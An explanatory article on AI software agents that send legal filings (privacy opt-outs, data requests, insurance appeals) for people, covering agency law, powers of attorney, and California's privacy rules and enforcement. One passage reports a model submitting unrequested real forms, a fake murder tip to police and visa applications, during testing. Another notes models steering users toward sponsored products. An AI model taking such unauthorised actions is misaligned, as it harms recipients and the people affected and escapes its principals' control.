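# When software agents exercise a person's legal rights on their behalf

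## What does it mean for software to exercise a person's rights?

Many legal rights have no effect until someone invokes them. In California, a company that sells personal data may generally keep selling an adult's data until that person objects, and an insurer that has refused a claim rarely looks at it again unless the policyholder appeals. A *filing* is any request, opt-out, complaint, objection or appeal that exercises such a right. Filings take time and some knowledge of procedure, so people have long turned to lawyers, accountants and other intermediaries for help. *RADAR*, a World Bank study of government websites (Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda, 2026), describes one such intermediary, the cybercafé employee who has been through the process before. AI systems now help with filings too. Some only write text, while others can also operate a website.

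An invented example shows what the work consists of. Ana, who does not exist, lives in California and wants three things done:

- an opt-out sent to 200 companies, telling them not to sell or share her personal data;
- a copy of the file that her insurer holds on her;
- an appeal against the same insurer's denial of a claim.

Ana uses an AI system for all of it. She is the *principal*, the person whose right is being exercised. The AI system that prepares or sends her filings is a *software agent*. This term is not a claim about the system's legal status, since the law uses "agent" more narrowly. The company that runs the system is the *provider*. The 200 companies and the insurer are *recipients*, and in other cases the recipient would be a regulator, a court or a public agency. The *mandate* is what Ana has allowed the agent to do, with limits on subject, recipient, time and disclosure.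 Her mandate for the opt-outs might cover sale and sharing only, the 200 companies on her list, the period until the end of June, and the use of her name and email address but not her date of birth.

The software agent's authority comes from that mandate. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on AI agents that fill forms and draft messages inside a user's online accounts, calls their authority "derivative", meaning that they act through rights the user already has and assert none of their own. So a filing outside the mandate exercises no one's right, even if the insurer cannot tell it from a proper one.

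### Three degrees of delegation

Ana can hand over more or less of the job to software. In *drafting*, the software writes the appeal and Ana sends it. In *approved sending*, the software prepares the filing, shows it to her, and submits it once she agrees. Under a *standing instruction*, she states what she wants once ("opt me out of any company that sells my data"), and the software files whenever it finds a case where the instruction applies.

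These arrangements differ in when a person last looks at the filing. When Ana sends the letter herself, she has the finished text in front of her. With approved sending, she sees what the software displays. For 200 opt-outs, that will probably be one screen with one button, so her approval may mean little. Under a standing instruction, she may first learn of a filing from the recipient's reply.

Ad Hoc's *Designing for delegation*, an article on how government services could accommodate AI agents, uses a similar scale in one example. An agent renewing a business license discovers that the owner's address has changed. The owner can have the agent stop and leave the update to them, make the update after they confirm, or make the update and complete the renewal automatically. The choice applies to a single step, which seems right. Ana could reasonably give a standing instruction for the opt-outs,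 approve the request for her file, and send the appeal herself, while letting the software collect documents for the appeal without asking.

### What people delegate now

In dealings with government, at least, software usually drafts text for a person to submit. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 surges in demand that officials or reputable secondary sources attribute to AI. Almost all involved text that a language model wrote and a person then submitted by hand, and autonomous website navigation was "not yet evident". Records of what people ask chatbots are consistent with this. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, about 18.7% of political conversations concern government services and only 4.8% concern elections and voting. A substantial share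 of the political use is work on documents and dealings with institutions, the paperwork that public programs impose.

None of the 84 cases involves an agent that submitted a filing itself, but this is weaker evidence that such agents aren't in use than it seems. Officials can recognize AI in a long free-text complaint by reading it. Schmitz and colleagues point out that a web form with a few short fields may look the same whoever filled it in, so agents could already be submitting such forms without anyone attributing the filings to AI.

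Newer evidence shows that software can complete a submission without supervision, but gives little indication of how often people ask it to. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two consumer products, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, that can search for and book a flight unsupervised. The evidence on official forms comes mostly from accidents. In October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), that its model Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. One such submission was an invented tip about an unsolved homicide, which Claude sent to a Philadelphia police website in July during an automated test. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), police said the tip was flagged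 as spam and never reached the center that vets such information. The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026), reported that Anthropic's agents had also filled out visa applications on the State Department's website. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports 20 applications, one in May and 19 in August, none of which had been processed when reviewers found them.

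Nobody had asked for these filings, so they exercised no one's rights and are not examples of delegation. They do show that a current model can complete and submit a government form unaided.

The closest thing to a deliberate test ended before an appeal was submitted. In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, describes asking OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model act on a user's behalf, whether the council tax band of his house was fair. (The band determines how much local tax a British household pays.) The agent replied that his band was higher than all his neighbors' and suggested next steps, and Loosemore stopped it there. He believes that with one more click it would have compared floor areas and past sale prices, written a better appeal than he would have, and submitted it, at a cost of about 12p. This is a prediction, though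 an informed one, because Loosemore uses these tools.

Government websites may still block an agent. Jordan and colleagues had AI agents look for the official service that issues birth certificates in each of 166 countries, and separately scored chatbots on how well they described 20 public services. The chatbots scored higher than the agents' average in every country, by a mean of 2.37 points on a ten-point scale. Because the two scores measure different things, the direction of the gap matters more than its size. The agents stopped wherever a site required a login or other personal credential, and did not try to defeat bot detection. The study therefore shows how hard it was to reach the form, but not whether an agent with Ana's password could have completed it. The last runs were in April and May 2026, and models have improved since.

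Software mostly drafts, but people already delegate the sending of privacy requests, and the service need not involve much AI. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises the businesses receiving these requests, described a surge of mobile apps ahead of 2026. A consumer downloads the app and signs up, and the company behind it sends privacy requests to numerous businesses, which is nearly the same as Ana's first errand. The firm gives no counts, and its clients have an interest in the matter, but the pattern is plausible because an opt-out is short and much the same for every company, while an appeal depends on the facts of one case.

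### How a filing differs from a purchase

Letting software file Ana's appeal differs from letting it book her a flight, in part because filings offer less chance to undo a mistake. A mistaken booking usually costs money, and the buyer can often undo it. For example, US rules require airlines to let customers either hold a fare or cancel a booking without penalty for 24 hours, provided they book at least a week before departure.

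The recipient of a valid filing has to deal with it, unlike a seller, who can usually turn a customer away. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, data protection law gives an organization one month to answer a request for a copy of personal data, with two more months for complex or numerous requests. California's privacy act gives a business 45 days, which it can extend once by another 45. (Which law governs Ana's insurance file depends on the kind of insurance.) Every filing therefore takes the recipient's time as well as the sender's, and software saves only the sender's time. Loosemore's 12p would have paid for an appeal, but a public official would still have had to read it.

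Filings also tend to disclose personal data. The insurer cannot find Ana's file unless she identifies herself, and its reply may contain her medical or financial history. If the reply goes to an impostor, her privacy request has caused a privacy breach. Opt-outs carry some risk too, since a company on the list that had no data on Ana now has her name and email address. Fisher Phillips notes the irony that people who use these apps give a significant amount of personal information to another party.

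Filing too early can also harm a person's case. Suppose Ana is insured through an employer's health plan. US federal rules give her at least 180 days to appeal a denial, but the plan may offer only one round of internal appeal, and a court that later hears the dispute will often consider only the documents the plan had when it made its decision. A software agent that files overnight, before her doctor's letter arrives, meets the deadline but may permanently damage her case. Some filings can also leave the principal worse off than not filing. In England, for example, challenging a council tax band can result in a higher band.

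Last, a person filing an appeal or a court claim states facts, sometimes under a formal declaration that they are true, whereas a person placing a purchase order states almost none. In England and Wales, a court claim includes a statement of truth, and anyone who makes a false one without honestly believing it risks proceedings for contempt of court. US federal law accepts many written declarations in place of sworn statements if the signer makes them under penalty of perjury. Ana cannot honestly vouch for a sentence she has not read, so she has to read the final text of filings like these, however well the software writes. A standing instruction alone is therefore not enough.

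Ana's appeal may have all of these features, but the opt-outs have few. She asserts little in an opt-out, faces no deadline, and can repeat one that fails. How much she can sensibly delegate depends at least as much on the filing as on the quality of the software.

### Authentication, authorization and audit

A recipient checking whether a filing is genuine may want *authentication*, which establishes who a person is; *authorization*, which establishes that this person allowed a particular act; or an *audit*, which examines afterwards what happened.

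A business can verify a person's identity without establishing that she authorized what an agent does for her. If Ana logs in to her insurer's website with her password and a code from her phone, and a software agent working in her account files an appeal she never asked for, the appeal is unauthorized even though the login was genuine. An app can also hold a permission that someone else signed in Ana's name. Fisher Phillips advises businesses to confirm both the agent's authority and the consumer's identity. Identity also matters because the rights depend on where the consumer lives, and people who sign up through an app sometimes give the wrong state.

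Audit comes too late to replace either check. Ad Hoc keeps it separate, with one screen where a person sets limits beforehand and another that lists what the agent did while they were offline. In the example, the agent updates an address at 2:12 a.m., pays a $75 fee at 2:18 and submits the license renewal at 2:34, and the owner can reverse some actions later. A log like that would show Ana which companies had received her opt-out, but it could not take back a date of birth the software had disclosed or restore an appeal the software had used up. It would also be of limited use unless someone had recorded the mandate, because the log would not show which actions Ana had allowed.

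Ana's errands raise three problems. The first is proof, because a recipient has to establish that Ana is a real person and allowed the filing, without asking for so much evidence that the right becomes useless. The second is volume, because software makes filings easy to send but the recipient must still deal with each one. The third is overstepping, because software that can file for Ana can also file something she did not want, send a filing to the wrong recipient, or disclose more about her than she agreed to.

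## Can a program hold legal authority to act for someone?

Under current US law, a program can't hold legal authority to act for someone. A program may write and send Ana's appeal, and the appeal may be valid, but the authority belongs to Ana or to a company acting for her. Whose authority it is matters to her insurer, because an appeal filed by a representative requires different proof from one Ana files herself.

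The rules come from agency law, the mostly judge-made law on how one person acts for another. The standard US summary is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), usually called the Restatement. Courts often follow it but don't have to, because the institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars.

### How a person gets authority

Suppose Ana asks her brother Luis, instead of a program, to deal with the insurer. Under the Restatement, Luis becomes her agent when Ana shows that she wants him to act for her and under her control, and he agrees. Their consent can be informal or implied (Kleinberger, 2011, *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency*), so neither has to sign anything. Luis then has a duty to act loyally for Ana's benefit, stay within his authority, and not use her confidential information for his own purposes.

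Luis has *actual authority* to take a step for Ana if, at the time, he reasonably believes from her words or conduct toward him that she wants him to take it. This authority also covers incidental steps, such as phoning the insurer for the claim number. It can end without Ana saying anything. If the insurer pays the claim in May, Luis should realize that she no longer wants an appeal in June, so he no longer has authority to file one. A program following a standing instruction may not detect such a change.

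*Apparent authority* depends on what the insurer has seen. If Ana writes to the insurer that Luis is handling her appeal, the insurer can reasonably believe that he has authority and trace that belief to her. If the insurer has only Luis's word, he has no apparent authority, however convincing he sounds. Likewise, an email from a software agent saying that it represents Ana does not by itself give the agent apparent authority.

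Luis can lose actual authority but keep apparent authority. His actual authority ends as soon as he has notice that Ana wants him to stop. But if the insurer doesn't know this, an appeal he files the next day may still bind Ana and use up her only internal appeal. Anyone who cancels a filing service should therefore also tell the recipients of its filings.

The answer is less clear when software files through Ana's own account. *Delegating to Machines* (2026), conference slides from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests that a merchant could reasonably infer authority from the authenticated login. But an insurer that sees only the login will probably think Ana herself is filing. Apparent authority is then an awkward fit, because the insurer has no belief about an agent.

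### When authority is missing

If Luis files without authority, Ana can still adopt the filing afterwards, which is called *ratification*. According to DeMott's *Ratification*, this binds the principal as if the agent had had actual authority when he acted. The Ninth Circuit's *Ratification*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, requires a conscious decision made with full knowledge of the relevant events. Ana doesn't have to announce her decision. According to Ham's *Breach of Warranty of Authority*, conduct is enough if it justifies a reasonable assumption that she consents, so Ana might ratify an appeal by sending the insurer more documents to support it.

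Ana can ratify what Luis did only if he acted for her or claimed to. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* describes a case in which the plaintiff argued that five companies had ratified an unlawful text-message advertisement. The court disagreed because the sender was not their agent and had not claimed to be.

Ratification can also come too late. In 1994 the US Supreme Court dismissed a petition that the Federal Election Commission had filed without the required authorization from the Solicitor General, who approved it only after the filing deadline had passed. By this reasoning, Ana could probably ratify an unauthorized opt-out, which has no deadline, but perhaps not an unauthorized appeal that she discovers after the deadline for appealing.

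Luis may pass the work to someone else, a *subagent*, only if he has actual or apparent authority to do so, and he remains responsible to Ana for what the subagent does. This matters for filing services, where several companies may handle one request.

By presenting himself as Ana's agent, Luis also implicitly promises the insurer that he has her authority. Lawyers call this the *implied warranty of authority*. In *Sullivan v. Mancini* (Connecticut, 1925), the court reasoned that a person who presents himself as an agent necessarily represents that he has authority and invites the other side to act on that. If Luis has no authority, he may owe the insurer compensation. He can avoid this liability by giving the insurer notice that he makes no such promise, and Ana can release him from it by ratifying what he did.

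### Why a program is not an agent

Under the Restatement, "any person" may ordinarily serve as an agent, and an agent's own legal capacity affects only the agent's duties and liabilities. A program does not qualify because it is not a person. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, quotes the official comment on this point: "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The reason given is that a program has no legal capacity to hold rights or incur obligations.

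Better models still can't hold legal authority to act for someone, because they lack the legal status to do so. Even a program that writes better appeals than any insurance lawyer has no legal capacity. AI developers can't change this rule, but a court or legislature could.

### What a power of attorney adds

Luis's authority may be real, but the insurer cannot see a conversation between him and Ana. A *power of attorney*, a signed document in which Ana gives him authority, lets him show it. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law that many US states have enacted, sets out when a recipient may rely on such a document. (California, where Ana lives, has its own statute with comparable rules.)

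The act gives the most protection to recipients of an *acknowledged* document, one whose signature a notary or similar official appears to have verified. The West Virginia Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* is one enacted version. A recipient that accepts the document in good faith may presume that the signature is genuine, and may treat the authority as valid and current unless it actually knows otherwise. The drafters deliberately put the risk of an invalid document on the principal. The recipient does not have to investigate, but it may ask the agent to certify facts under penalty of perjury. It may also ask for a translation, or for a lawyer's opinion if it gives its reason in writing.

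The drafters wanted to stop recipients from rejecting valid documents. In a 2002 national survey, 63% of respondents reported occasional difficulty getting a power of attorney accepted, and another 17% reported frequent difficulty. The act also penalizes refusal. A recipient has seven business days to accept an acknowledged document or to ask for a certification, translation or opinion, and five more business days after receiving what it asked for. It may not insist on its own form. If it refuses without a valid reason, a court can order it to accept the document and pay the legal fees of the dispute. States can choose to limit the penalty to documents on the standard statutory form. The valid reasons for refusal are fairly broad, and include a good-faith belief that the document is invalid or does not cover the act in question.

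A power of attorney written in general terms can cover insurance, legal claims and government benefits. Some acts need express authorization because they put the principal's property or estate plan at risk. These include making gifts, creating or changing a trust, changing who will receive a life insurance payout, and waiving a survivor's benefit under a pension. Delegating the agent's authority also needs express authorization, but filing an appeal does not. If Luis holds Ana's power of attorney, he needs her express permission to have a company take over the appeal. He doesn't need it to draft the appeal with a chatbot, as long as the chatbot counts as a tool.

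Under the act, an agent must be an individual or an organization, so Ana also could not leave Luis out by naming the software in the document. She would have to name the provider.

### Germany's right to reject

German law gives the recipient much broader grounds to refuse. Section 174 of the Civil Code, reproduced in English by LawEuro (2021), covers one-sided legal acts, such as a notice ending a contract. If a representative performs one without presenting a letter of authorization, and the recipient rejects it for that reason without undue delay, the act has no effect, even if the representative had authority.

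*Die Zurückweisung einseitiger Rechtsgeschäfte gem. § 174 BGB* (Ostendorf, 2020) explains that only the original authorization document satisfies the rule, not a fax, photocopy, certified copy or email. A subagent has to prove both his own authority and that of the agent who appointed him. The principal cannot repair a rejected act, only repeat it, which may be too late. In Ostendorf's example, an employee sends a company's notice to end an office lease, and it arrives on September 30, the last possible day for that year. The landlord rejects it on October 1 because no authorization came with it, and the company has to keep the lease for at least another year.

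The recipient must also reject the act quickly. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has treated six days as too long, while the Federal Labor Court has been willing to allow a week. The recipient cannot reject the act at all if the principal told them about the authorization beforehand.

At least one court has applied the rule to a privacy request. According to Moos (2021), the Stuttgart appeal court held that a representative can request a person's data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, but that the company may reject the request if it doesn't include an original power of attorney. An Austrian ruling in the legal database JUSLINE, which does not rest on section 174, held that the right of access is strictly personal and that a representative may exercise it only on strict proof of authority. Ostendorf, writing before the Stuttgart decision, gives a reason to doubt it. He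 would limit section 174 to acts that by themselves change the recipient's legal position, such as a termination, and a request for a copy of data doesn't seem to be one.

A service that emails a scanned signature to 200 German companies therefore risks rejection by all of them. The person it acts for could prevent this by notifying each company in advance, but that would take about as much work as sending the requests herself. If she sends them herself and uses software only as a tool, section 174 should not apply, because she has no representative. In a 2012 case about an online flight booking, the Federal Court of Justice held that the person using a computer system, not the system itself, makes the declaration.

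### Three readings of Ana's assistant

The software could be Ana's tool, so that the filing is her own act. It could be its provider's tool, with the provider acting as her agent. Or it could be an agent in its own right.

The view that a program is a tool of its user has the most legal support. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which almost every US state has enacted, and the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 both cover "electronic agents", automated systems that act without a person reviewing each step. Despite the name, UETA's drafters described such a system as a tool of the person who uses it. As IAPP notes, electronic agents can form a valid contract under UETA even if no individual looked at the terms.

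TinyFish, a developer of web agents, points out that E-SIGN requires an electronic agent's action to be "legally attributable to the person to be bound". An electronic record is therefore not invalid just because software was involved, but whether it is attributable to Ana is a separate question. Both E-SIGN and UETA also concern transactions, chiefly contracts, and UETA applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically. An appeal to an insurer may well qualify, but it is harder to argue that a complaint to a regulator does.

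A recent appeals court ruling also treats the user as the one who acts. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser assistant that shops on Amazon for users, and Amazon sued under federal and California anti-hacking laws. A district court barred the assistant in March 2026. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on August 4 because the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers. The reasoning was narrow. Wu points out that the assistant ran in the browser on the user's own machine, and that the judges left open whether a provider with more control could itself count as entering the site. Agents increasingly run on the provider's servers. Entering a computer also differs from making a legal declaration, so the ruling only indirectly supports treating an appeal as Ana's own.

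Calling the software a tool works well when Ana sends a text she has read, and tolerably when she approves it on a screen. It becomes strained under a standing instruction, since the software may have chosen the company, the wording and the data to disclose. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its website chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own mistakes. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, use the case to warn against giving software a legal personhood that would shield its users from liability. By the same logic, if the software is Ana's tool, she could not disown a filing merely because the software wrote it.

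If the provider is the agent, the software is just a tool it uses, like a law firm's word processor. Wu reasons that the provider, not the code, can hold delegated authority and exceed it. This fits the privacy apps that Fisher Phillips described, whose business is to send requests for people who sign up. It fits a general chatbot less well, because an agent has to agree to act for the principal, and the provider may not know about Ana's errand. Terms of service that deny any agency relationship would be some evidence that the provider never agreed, but they would not settle the matter, since courts look at the actual relationship and not its label.

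In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues doubt that any company fits the role. One company may train the model, another host it and a third build the product. Each shapes what the software does, but none clearly meets the legal test alone, and the user has no contract with most of them. They also doubt that such companies would be loyal, citing a study in which most of the 23 language models tested recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents.

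The objection about divided control seems weaker for filings than for AI products in general. Ana deals with one company that offers to file for her, and that company can be responsible for any others it brings in. Loyalty is the more serious problem. Under the Restatement, an agent may use the principal's confidential information for its own purposes only if she consents, and her consent is valid only if the agent has dealt fairly with her and disclosed the material facts. A clause deep in the terms of service that lets a provider train its models on her medical records would probably not meet that standard.

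The idea that the software itself is the agent currently has little support. Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued in 2011 that the law would have to accept legal personhood for programs as they became more independent. Personhood would help recipients in one way, because the rules on apparent authority and ratification would apply directly. But agency law also assumes an agent who can keep promises and pay for breaking them. An insurer misled about Ana's wishes would gain nothing from a program's warranty of authority. Cheong and colleagues observe that liability cannot deter software, which has no assets or reputation to lose. Kolt (2026) similarly cautions that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Desai and Riedl use agency law as a list of goals for designers, such as setting limits on authority and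 avoiding conflicts of interest, without giving software the legal status of an agent.

The filing is therefore either Ana's own or one the provider makes on her behalf, and this can differ from one errand to the next. The insurer often can't tell which it is, because an email from Ana's address looks the same whether she wrote it, approved it or never saw it. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose a digital record that would let a recipient verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent acts for, and what that person has permitted.

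### What California's definition changes

The *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), issued by the state's privacy agency (CPPA), define an authorized agent as "a natural person or a business entity" acting with the consumer's permission. Software is neither, so a program cannot be Ana's authorized agent even if she gives it permission, though the company that runs it can.

If Ana uses software to send her 200 opt-outs in her own name, they are ordinary consumer requests, and the rules on authorized agents do not apply. If a company sends them for her, it is an authorized agent, and the recipients may ask for proof that she gave permission. Her browser could also send an opt-out signal, which California's regulations allow a "platform, technology, or mechanism" to send on the consumer's behalf. California therefore lets people exercise a right through technology without an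 agent, but only by sending one fixed message.

IAPP lists it as an open question whether AI agents can submit privacy requests in bulk. The definition partly answers this. AI agents can't submit requests as authorized agents, but the definition doesn't prohibit Ana or a company from using one to submit them. A request that opens "I am an AI agent acting for Ana" identifies neither Ana nor a company as the requester, which gives the business a reason to query it. The request should state either that Ana is making it or that a named company is making it for her.

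### Acts that need a person

People cannot delegate some acts to anyone, including software. Under the Restatement, if an act is not delegable, an agent's performance of it does not count as the principal's. Sworn statements are the clearest example. Luis cannot swear to what Ana remembers of a phone call with her doctor, and neither can a program. A Californian who uses the procedure for sworn complaints in the CPPA's regulations must swear to the complaint herself, even if software wrote all of it.

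The law reserves other acts for qualified people. In England and Wales, a party's lawyer may sign the statement of truth on a court claim for the party. A taxpayer's representative before the US Internal Revenue Service must generally be an individual with the right to practice there, such as a lawyer or accountant, which rules out companies as well as programs. In US courts, people may generally represent themselves, but a nonlawyer may not represent someone else, even with a power of attorney. Ana is much better off here if the software is only her tool, because she can use it to write her own court papers and still represent herself. A provider that files them as her agent may be practicing law without a license.

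IAPP asks whether other acts, such as waiving legal rights or accepting an arbitration clause, should also always require a human.

Ana's insurance appeal is easier to delegate. US federal rules require an employer's health plan to let an authorized representative pursue an appeal, though the plan may set reasonable procedures for checking the authorization. Luis could file it for her. If the appeal includes a sworn declaration about what happened to her, she has to sign that part herself.

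## What proof can a company ask of a privacy agent?

In California, the proof a company can ask for depends on the type of request. When an authorized agent sends an opt-out, the company may ask for the consumer's signed permission and very little else. When the agent requests a copy of the consumer's data, the company may also check with the consumer directly.

These rules come from the version of the CPPA's privacy regulations that took effect on January 1, 2026. They apply when a person or a company files for someone else. If Ana uses software to file in her own name, a company may ask her only for what it could ask of any other consumer.

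### The rules by type of request

Californians can opt out of the sale or sharing of their data, and can limit a company's use of sensitive data, such as precise location, to a short list of purposes. They can also opt out of some automated decisions, and businesses already making them have until January 1, 2027 to comply.

| Request | What the company may ask of the agent | What it may ask of the consumer |
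|---|---|---|
| Opt out of sale or sharing (section 7026) | Signed permission | Only details it needs to carry out the request |
| Limit the use of sensitive data (section 7027) | Signed permission | Only details it needs to carry out the request |
| Opt out of automated decisions (section 7221) | Signed permission | Only details it needs to carry out the request |
| Get a copy of data, delete it or correct it (section 7063) | Signed permission | To verify her identity, or to confirm that she gave permission |
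| Get a copy, delete or correct, with a power of attorney (section 7063) | Presumably the document itself | Neither of the section 7063 checks |
| Get an explanation of an automated decision (section 7222) | Not stated | To verify her identity |

An electronic signature is enough, so Ana can sign the permission in an app. These sections don't require a separate permission for each company, so one document could probably cover all 200 opt-outs. It should list the kinds of request it covers, because a company may refuse to deal with an agent if the document doesn't show that Ana authorized the agent to act for her.

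When an agent requests a copy, a deletion or a correction, the company may not make the consumer submit the request again herself. This recent protection was not in the January 2025 text of *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 11 § 7063*, which did not stop a company from accepting an agent's request and then making the consumer repeat it.

A power of attorney removes the section 7063 checks, but a company isn't allowed to require one. That matters because the document must meet the requirements of California's Probate Code, including a notary's acknowledgment or two witnesses, and few people would go to that trouble for a copy of their shopping history. Even a valid power of attorney may not remove every check, because other sections still require the company to have a reasonable way of verifying identity and to refuse to release specific pieces of data if it can't verify the person. Presumably the agent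 would then have to supply the identifying details.

The last row of the table seems to show a gap in the rules. A company has to verify the consumer's identity before it explains an automated decision, but section 7063 does not list requests for such explanations, so it is unclear what proof an agent has to provide.

The regulations also require the agent to keep the consumer's information reasonably secure and to use it only to fulfill her requests, verify them or prevent fraud. Agency law would let Ana consent to other uses, but Section 7063 has no exception for consent, so a filing service that trained its AI models on her data would probably break the rule even if she had accepted terms that allowed it.

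### Why an opt-out needs less proof

The California Privacy Protection Agency explained its reasoning in its *Order of Decision* (2025) about the carmaker Honda. An impostor can do real harm by obtaining, deleting or changing someone's data, but little or none by opting that person out. If a stranger obtains a copy of Ana's data, she can't get it back. If the stranger only opts her out, the company stops selling her data, the stranger learns nothing about her, and she can opt back in.

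This seems broadly right, though a false opt-out can sometimes do harm. In one of the regulations' examples, a grocery store removes a customer from its loyalty program because she opted out. The store may do this if the discounts are reasonably related to the value of her data, so Ana could lose her coupons over a false opt-out. The agency's reasoning also leaves out the company's loss of whatever it earned from the data.

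The company may refuse an opt-out if it has a good-faith, reasonable and documented belief that the request is fraudulent, but it must tell the requester why. The belief must be about a particular request, so a company probably could not refuse every request from one app merely because the messages look alike. It also has few ways to test a suspicion, since it may not ask Ana whether she gave the agent permission.

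An agent that honestly says it is acting for Ana also faces more checks than one that pretends to be her. Under the rules, a company that receives an opt-out in Ana's own name is not allowed to ask for signed permission or proof of identity. A filing service could therefore avoid the permission check by filling in the web form as if it were Ana, and so could an impostor. The signed permission probably stops few determined fraudsters, and is more useful as a record of what Ana allowed.

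### How strangers obtained other people's data

The danger of false access requests is well documented, mainly by experiments from the first years of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The best known, *GDPArrrrr* (Pavur and Knerr, 2019), tested whether the right of access could help an identity thief. With Knerr's consent, Pavur posed as her and asked about 150 companies for all the data they held on her. The first 75 letters used only her name, email addresses and phone numbers. The other 75 could also use details from the first replies, such as her home address.

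Of the 83 companies that held data on Knerr, 24% sent it without verifying the requester's identity. Another 16% asked for identification that would have been easy to forge, which Pavur did not provide, and 39% asked for strong identification. Most of the rest ignored the letter, wrongly replied that they had no data, or deleted her data by mistake. The data Pavur received included her US Social Security number and passwords that had leaked in earlier breaches.

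*Personal Information Leakage by Abusing the GDPR 'Right of Access'* (Di Martino et al., 2019) tested whether 55 organizations would give a person's data to an impostor who used forged documents and information from public sources such as social media. Fifteen gave full access to the target's data, including financial transactions and location history. The researchers told the organizations about the weaknesses and tested 40 of them again about two years later. They reported in 2022 that 53% of those that had been vulnerable had not fixed the problem, and that some that had passed the first test now had weaker checks.

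These samples are small and the results are several years old, so the percentages are weak evidence about companies today. The researchers also impersonated the data's owner, not an agent. Posing as an agent may be easier, because a company usually has no copy of Ana's signature to compare with the one on the permission. For access requests, the most important check is therefore confirming directly with the consumer, which works only if the company uses contact details it already had. If it writes to an email address that first appeared in the request, an impostor can confirm the false permission himself.

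### How much certainty about identity is enough?

California's regulations require a company to be more certain of a requester's identity as the possible harm increases. For a list of the *categories* of data a company holds, matching two details from the consumer with details on file may be enough. For the data itself, the regulations suggest three matching details and a declaration, signed under penalty of perjury, that the requester is the consumer. The standard for deletion and correction varies; for example, deleting family photographs may require more certainty than deleting a browsing history.

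Requiring matching details would not necessarily have stopped Pavur, because his first letters already contained a name, email addresses and phone numbers. The regulations partly address this by requiring a company to consider whether the details are robust enough to resist fraud. The declaration deters only people who expect to get caught. It also limits what Ana can delegate, since neither her brother Luis nor a filing service can truthfully sign a statement that they are Ana.

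If the consumer has a password-protected account, the company may rely on its usual login, as long as she logs in again before it releases anything. This is probably the best of these methods against strangers. It is weaker against a software agent that goes beyond what she authorized, because the agent may have her password.

The regulations also limit what a company can demand for security. It has to try checking against the information it already holds before it asks for more, and it must delete anything new it collected for the check, except records it has to keep. It can't charge the consumer or her agent for verification, and if it wants a notarized statement, it has to pay for the notary.

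### The Honda and Ford decisions

In March 2025 the agency fined Honda $632,500, partly because of how Honda treated agents. Honda used one web form for five kinds of privacy request. It had eight required fields, including a full address and phone number, although Honda generally needed only two details to find someone in its database. The form had a box for agents to tick but took only the consumer's contact details, and Honda then required the consumer to confirm the agent's permission. A company may require that confirmation for an access request but not for an opt-out.

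Between July 1 and September 23, 2023, Honda asked at least 119 consumers for too much information, denied at least 20 requests because the consumer had not verified their identity, and made at least 14 consumers confirm that they had given their agent permission. The order attributes $382,500 of the fine to these 153 people, or $2,500 each. According to the CPPA's announcement, that is the maximum for one unintentional violation, before an adjustment for inflation. The rest of the fine was for other problems, such as missing contracts with advertising companies.

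At this rate the 14 confirmations cost Honda $35,000, a trivial sum for a carmaker, but a company that demanded confirmation of 10,000 opt-outs would face $25 million. The rule may therefore matter more as filing services grow, because a company commits another violation each time it puts an agent's request through the same unlawful check.

Honda also had to put opt-outs on a separate form, let agents enter their own contact details, and stop requiring consumers to confirm permission for opt-outs and limits. It settled without admitting liability, so no court has tested the agency's interpretation in this case. The interpretation follows the text closely, since only section 7063 mentions direct confirmation and it does not cover opt-outs.

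The second carmaker, Ford, lost on a much lighter check. After a consumer filled in Ford's form, Ford sent an email with a button to click. If the consumer didn't click it, Ford treated the request as expired, and dozens of opt-outs missed the legal deadline as a result. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Order of Decision* (2026) accepts that Ford did not intend to verify anyone's identity, but treats the email step as a violation anyway. The board adopted the order on February 27, 2026, with a fine of $375,703, and the agency announced it on March 5. In that announcement, CalPrivacy's *Ford to Change Practices, Pay Fine for Adding Unnecessary Friction* (2026), the head of enforcement compared the extra step to one in an online checkout, where it can make customers give up. (CalPrivacy is the agency's newer name.)

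The ban on verifying identity in the Ford case also covers opt-outs that come through an agent, so a company that puts those opt-outs through an email check takes the same risk, although none of the findings against Ford concern agents. Ford's form also made users pass a test to show they were not robots, which could be a harder obstacle for a software agent than the email check. The order mentions this test without objecting to it, but the agency did not rule on it there.

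### Later cases and a consultation

The agency has kept bringing such cases. In August 2026 it settled with an Iowa data broker that allegedly demanded unnecessary information from people who wanted to opt out, according to Law360's *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st Privacy Action Against Data Broker*. The broker was apparently LocateSmarter, because it is the only company that CalPrivacy's *Board decisions* lists that month under both the privacy act and the state's data broker law.

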